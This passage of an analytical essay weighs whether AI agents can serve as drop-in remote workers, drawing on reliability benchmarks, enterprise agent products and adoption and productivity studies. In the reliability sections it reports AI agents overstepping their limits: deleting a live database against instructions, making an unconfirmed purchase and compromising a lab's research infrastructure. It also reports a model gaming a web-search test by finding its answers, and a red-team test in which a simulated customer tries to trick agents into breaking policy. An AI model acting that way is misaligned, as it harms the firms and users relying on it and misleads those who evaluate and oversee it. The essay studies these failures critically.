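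In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is strong evidence that respecting limits is a separate quality from being able to do the work, since OpenAI held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. It presumably considered that model's behaviour acceptable, but the release doesn't show how often the model oversteps its scope.

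Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, disputes that the best-known incident, in July, is a sign that AI is beyond human control. He says that a person at OpenAI started the test, and that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach. This is a fair reply to claims about uncontrollable AI, but it is less reassuring to an employer, because a firewall cuts an agent off from other systems and a drop-in worker needs access to them.

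An office agent might hold logins for the firm's email, customer records and bank. Permission settings can stop it from opening certain files or making payments above a set amount, but they can't capture everything an employee understands about authority. A bookkeeper with permission to pay suppliers knows to ask before paying one that the firm is suing. Written instructions can cover more of these cases, but an agent may not follow them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

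Even rare violations become a problem when agents take many actions. An agent that oversteps once in 10,000 actions and takes 2,000 actions a day will do so about once in a working week. A firm running 50 copies of that agent can expect ten violations a day. If the firm then has to suspend the model, it loses all 50 workers at once. OpenAI had a similar disruption in July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

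In customer service, newer models follow rules much better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations on the airline tasks, and most of those that remained weren't severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. In a separate test by Kirgis, a simulated customer tried to trick agents into granting exceptions to company policy. The customer easily fooled older models but never fooled the four newest.

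These tests mainly show whether an agent follows a rule when a customer wants it broken. An agent with a difficult technical goal may instead break a rule because doing so helps it succeed. Kirgis describes a mild case in which Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a web-search test, identified which one, and obtained the answers. Kirgis sees this more as a sign of intelligence than of danger, but a client paying for research would want assurance that the agent hadn't taken a similar shortcut.

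### Testing the claim that reliability keeps improving

Optimists can reply that reliability has improved with each generation and will keep improving. METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. On that view, a wide gap between the two horizons only means that reliable performance comes later. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes is close to the 50% horizon of 60 minutes that METR gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a year earlier. So on tasks of about an hour, the best models went from succeeding about half the time in early 2025 to about four times out of five in early 2026.

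This is encouraging, but the two trends are not independent evidence, because both horizons come from one curve and changes on the hardest tasks can affect the 80% figure. The consistency study, which ran the same tasks repeatedly, found much less improvement. It also gives little support for the idea that self-checking improves automatically as models become more capable, since discrimination on GAIA did not improve with capability.

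Users who check everything an assistant does could tolerate a year's delay for each step up in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could still be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable if it worked alone. Aschenbrenner's worker is supposed to work alone for weeks, so for his argument to hold, agents must meet the higher standard by the end of 2027.

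Reliability over many steps seems to be another limit that developers are gradually lifting, partly by teaching the error correction that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Self-checking is harder to classify, because training on tasks with automatic checks may not teach a model to judge work that no program can check. The clearest omission from Aschenbrenner's 2024 list is an agent's ability to stay within its authority. Longer memory, more thinking time and full use of a computer don't provide that ability, and each gives an agent more opportunity to exceed its authority. Premise 2 therefore seems wrong as the list stands. That doesn't refute premise 3, because training and tighter controls may solve the problem without a research breakthrough. But developers can't solve it just by giving models freer use of the abilities they already have.

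## Fitting AI workers into firms

An employer who trusted an agent to work alone would still have to fit it into the firm. Aschenbrenner's fifth premise is that a drop-in worker makes this easy. In Situational Awareness, he uses this premise to predict how the economic value of AI will arrive.

### The predicted jump

A drop-in worker is supposed to spare firms most of the "schlep" of rebuilding their workflows. Aschenbrenner thinks this rebuilding could take longer than unhobbling, so firms would still be learning to use more limited systems when drop-in workers arrived.

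Suppose a firm needs 18 months to rebuild its invoicing around an agent that handles only simple invoices. After 12 months, a developer starts selling an agent that handles all invoices. The firm gets almost nothing from the first agent, then suddenly a great deal from the second. If this happened in many firms, the economic value of AI would jump. Aschenbrenner presents such a jump as plausible but not certain. He calls it a "sonic boom", after the bang heard when a supersonic aircraft's pressure waves reach a listener together.

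The unhobbling forecast includes slow adoption until drop-in workers exist, so slow adoption before then doesn't count against it. But the forecast is weakened if firms get a lot of value from the limited systems in the meantime.

### What "drop in" takes for granted

Not all of a firm's arrangements for remote employees suit an agent.

| What a remote worker needs | How a firm provides it for a person | What changes for an agent |
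|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | The IT department creates logins that suit the job | The agent may act through another employee's accounts |
| Knowledge of the firm | Staff write a handbook and explain the rest | The agent has to ask for explanations and keep the answers |
| Someone to assign and check work | A manager does both | Agents can produce work faster than one person can read it |
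| Someone answerable for mistakes | The employee and the manager share responsibility | The firm can't discipline an agent, so a person has to answer for it |

### The products sold as coworkers

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Work that summer. Cowork runs on an employee's own computer, where it can read files, use connected programs and run scheduled tasks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, ChatGPT Work is part of a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser in one app. FutureCIO (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work can work in the background for hours while the user monitors its progress and approves important actions.

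A company-wide rollout takes a lot of preparation. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* recommends first assembling a team, including an owner for each data source, the administrators of the firm's login system, and two or three enthusiasts in each department to help their colleagues. The firm then carries out a security review and sets up groups and roles. After that, administrators switch on the connectors, and each employee links their own accounts. If administrators enforce the new login rules too early, they lock out everyone whose account isn't ready.

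Much of this set-up only has to be done once, as with any large software purchase. It would also be unfair to count all of it against the agent, because a new employee benefits from systems that the firm spent years building for people. But Anthropic also recommends training the staff to delegate whole tasks instead of chatting, and hiring a person doesn't usually require training the rest of the department.

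Cowork is also more like an assistant to each employee than an extra member of staff. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that employees have to approve the changes it makes through connectors task by task, unless an administrator changes a setting. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reported that operations, marketing, finance and legal teams were using Cowork for tasks surrounding their core work, such as project updates and presentations, but not for the core work itself. This is fairly strong evidence that Cowork wasn't yet a drop-in worker, since Anthropic had a strong incentive to claim more.

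OpenAI's workspace agents are closer to separate colleagues. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents with their own tools and memory that a whole team can share. Someone still has to set each one up, and the firm's Slack administrator may need to approve it before it can join a channel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*. OpenAI also lets administrators decide who can use each connected app and when ChatGPT must ask first.

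OpenAI's *Introducing Admin plugin* describes how the company's IT team uses an agent in Slack to handle employees' requests, check policies and act on support tickets. IT support probably suits an agent unusually well, because requests arrive in writing and many of the rules are already written down.

Colleagues also have to be willing to work with an agent. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack. He said people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. Brockman thinks this shows how much people care about their relationships and about helping each other. Another possible reason is that a person has to use some effort and goodwill to ask a favour, while an agent can ask everyone without using either.

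Either way, this is a problem for premise 5. New employees learn much of their job by asking questions, and an agent can't do the same if people resent its requests. OpenAI's staff are also probably more used to AI than almost anyone else.

### Adoption and revenue

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Scaling meant moving beyond experiments and pilots. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

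The share of respondents who said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax was also flat, at 37 per cent. This measure could miss some progress, since a firm that earned a little from AI in 2025 and a lot in 2026 would count the same in both years. But the share who attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6 per cent. Individuals were much more positive, with 80 per cent saying AI had made them more productive.

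The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes, found that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in almost five more years. Many of the firms using AI may use only a chatbot.

AI companies' revenue was growing fast. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported, and The Business Times put it at over $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

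Some of that money comes from consumers, and what businesses spend on AI may not pay off. Still, customers would be unlikely to increase their spending this quickly if they got little from the products. Nearly a third of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Many customers evidently found the limited systems worth integrating, and those systems became valuable earlier than the "sonic boom" forecast suggests.

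### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company supplied AI coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

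The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

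The gain also took time. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI, was about 50 per cent higher after three months and had doubled after nine. The typical pull request grew too, so they don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and by the end they covered about 84 per cent of pull requests.

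Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on failures in use or on how hard the new code would be to maintain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

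The company therefore had to reorganise its code review to benefit from the agents. Hiring more engineers would have caused less of a bottleneck, because engineers both write and review code. The company could have used agents in the same way if it had trusted them to review code as well as a senior engineer does. It had to reorganise partly because of what the agents couldn't yet do, so a true drop-in worker might not require such a change.

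### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the gains from AI shrink as work gets closer to a finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who used autocomplete and two types of coding agent.

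| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers explain this pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If X is that output, H is the human effort and the two have equal weight, the result of the stage is

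Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, comes from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose X and H both start at 1. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of X would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but the human contribution limits the gain whatever the weights are.

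The number of new apps grew sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The study doesn't cover software that firms write for their own use, which may have benefited more. Quartz (2026) notes that code can take weeks or months to reach users, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so delay may explain part of the gap.

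### Slow organisations or missing abilities?

McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganising firms, blames slow organisations for much of the delay. Tara Balakrishnan, an associate partner, writes in the report by Tinkoff and colleagues that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents whose organisations gained most from AI said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 respondents were in the successful group, and their organisations' success may have had other causes.

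As a precedent for this view, he and colleagues point out that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work and developed new skills.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel dismisses as "cope" the idea that AI is spreading slowly because all technology does. He argues that firms hire people all the time, so they would quickly take on AI systems with the same abilities. He cites Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, experienced immigrants join the economy immediately and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel expects AI workers to be easier to take on than people because they could read all of a firm's messages in minutes and share what other copies had learned. A firm could also start another copy of a model it had already vetted, without the risk of hiring a stranger.

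He said that if models could replace knowledge workers, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, because those workers earn tens of trillions. He put the AI labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below that level.

The gap between AI companies' revenue and knowledge workers' wages is now much smaller, but still large. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly earning about $105 billion a year between them. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their wages are about 290 times that. Patel expected models to start earning hundreds of billions by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, and revenue seems likely to reach that level early. Revenue may understate how much work AI does, though, because competition could make AI labour very cheap.

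Patel and Aschenbrenner agree on premise 5, since both expect firms to adopt a real AI worker quickly. Patel concludes from slow adoption that no such worker exists yet, mainly because models can't learn on the job as people do. He therefore disputes the claim that unhobbling has produced a worker, and his argument depends on premise 5.

The comparison with immigrants may make adoption look too easy. An employer can check a person's references and hold them responsible for their conduct. One employee's mistakes are also usually their own, while every copy of a model may share the same fault. After the incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions, a firm might hesitate to give even a very capable agent access to its bank account. Better models would help, but firms might also need time to work out rules and insurance.

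Ethan Mollick gives another explanation in One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*. He thinks models are already much more capable than most people realise, but chatbots make those abilities hard to use. He cites a study in which financial professionals used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. The model made them more productive, but its long, disorganised answers overwhelmed them and seem to have cancelled some of the gain.

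Bad interfaces are a hobble in Aschenbrenner's sense, because better software could fix them without a better model. McKinsey's survey provides little evidence about whether the new agent products have fixed them, because it ended in June, about two months after Cowork became generally available and before ChatGPT Work came out.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If a firm kept using the same model for a year and its gains continued to grow, the earlier delay would have been at least partly organisational. The slow rise that He and colleagues found fits this pattern, but better models came out during the same months. When the researchers tested an invented release date, in a month with no new model, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases, so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. Demirer and colleagues found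 that the gains in their data followed the timing of major model launches, which fits Patel's view better.

New firms would provide another test, because they have no old workflows to replace. If organisational habits are the main obstacle, firms founded around agents should do the same work with far fewer people. There is tentative evidence for this from the software company, where AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. However, the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may have made the agents' work easier.

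Freelance work could best show whether organisations or the agents' own limits are holding back adoption, because it requires so little integration. Claude Fable 5.2 already matches professionals on about two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's projects. If clients soon give agents most of the freelance work that agents can do, while firms rarely use them for office tasks they do equally well, organisations are probably the obstacle. If clients keep hiring people for those projects, the agents probably lack something that the tests don't measure.
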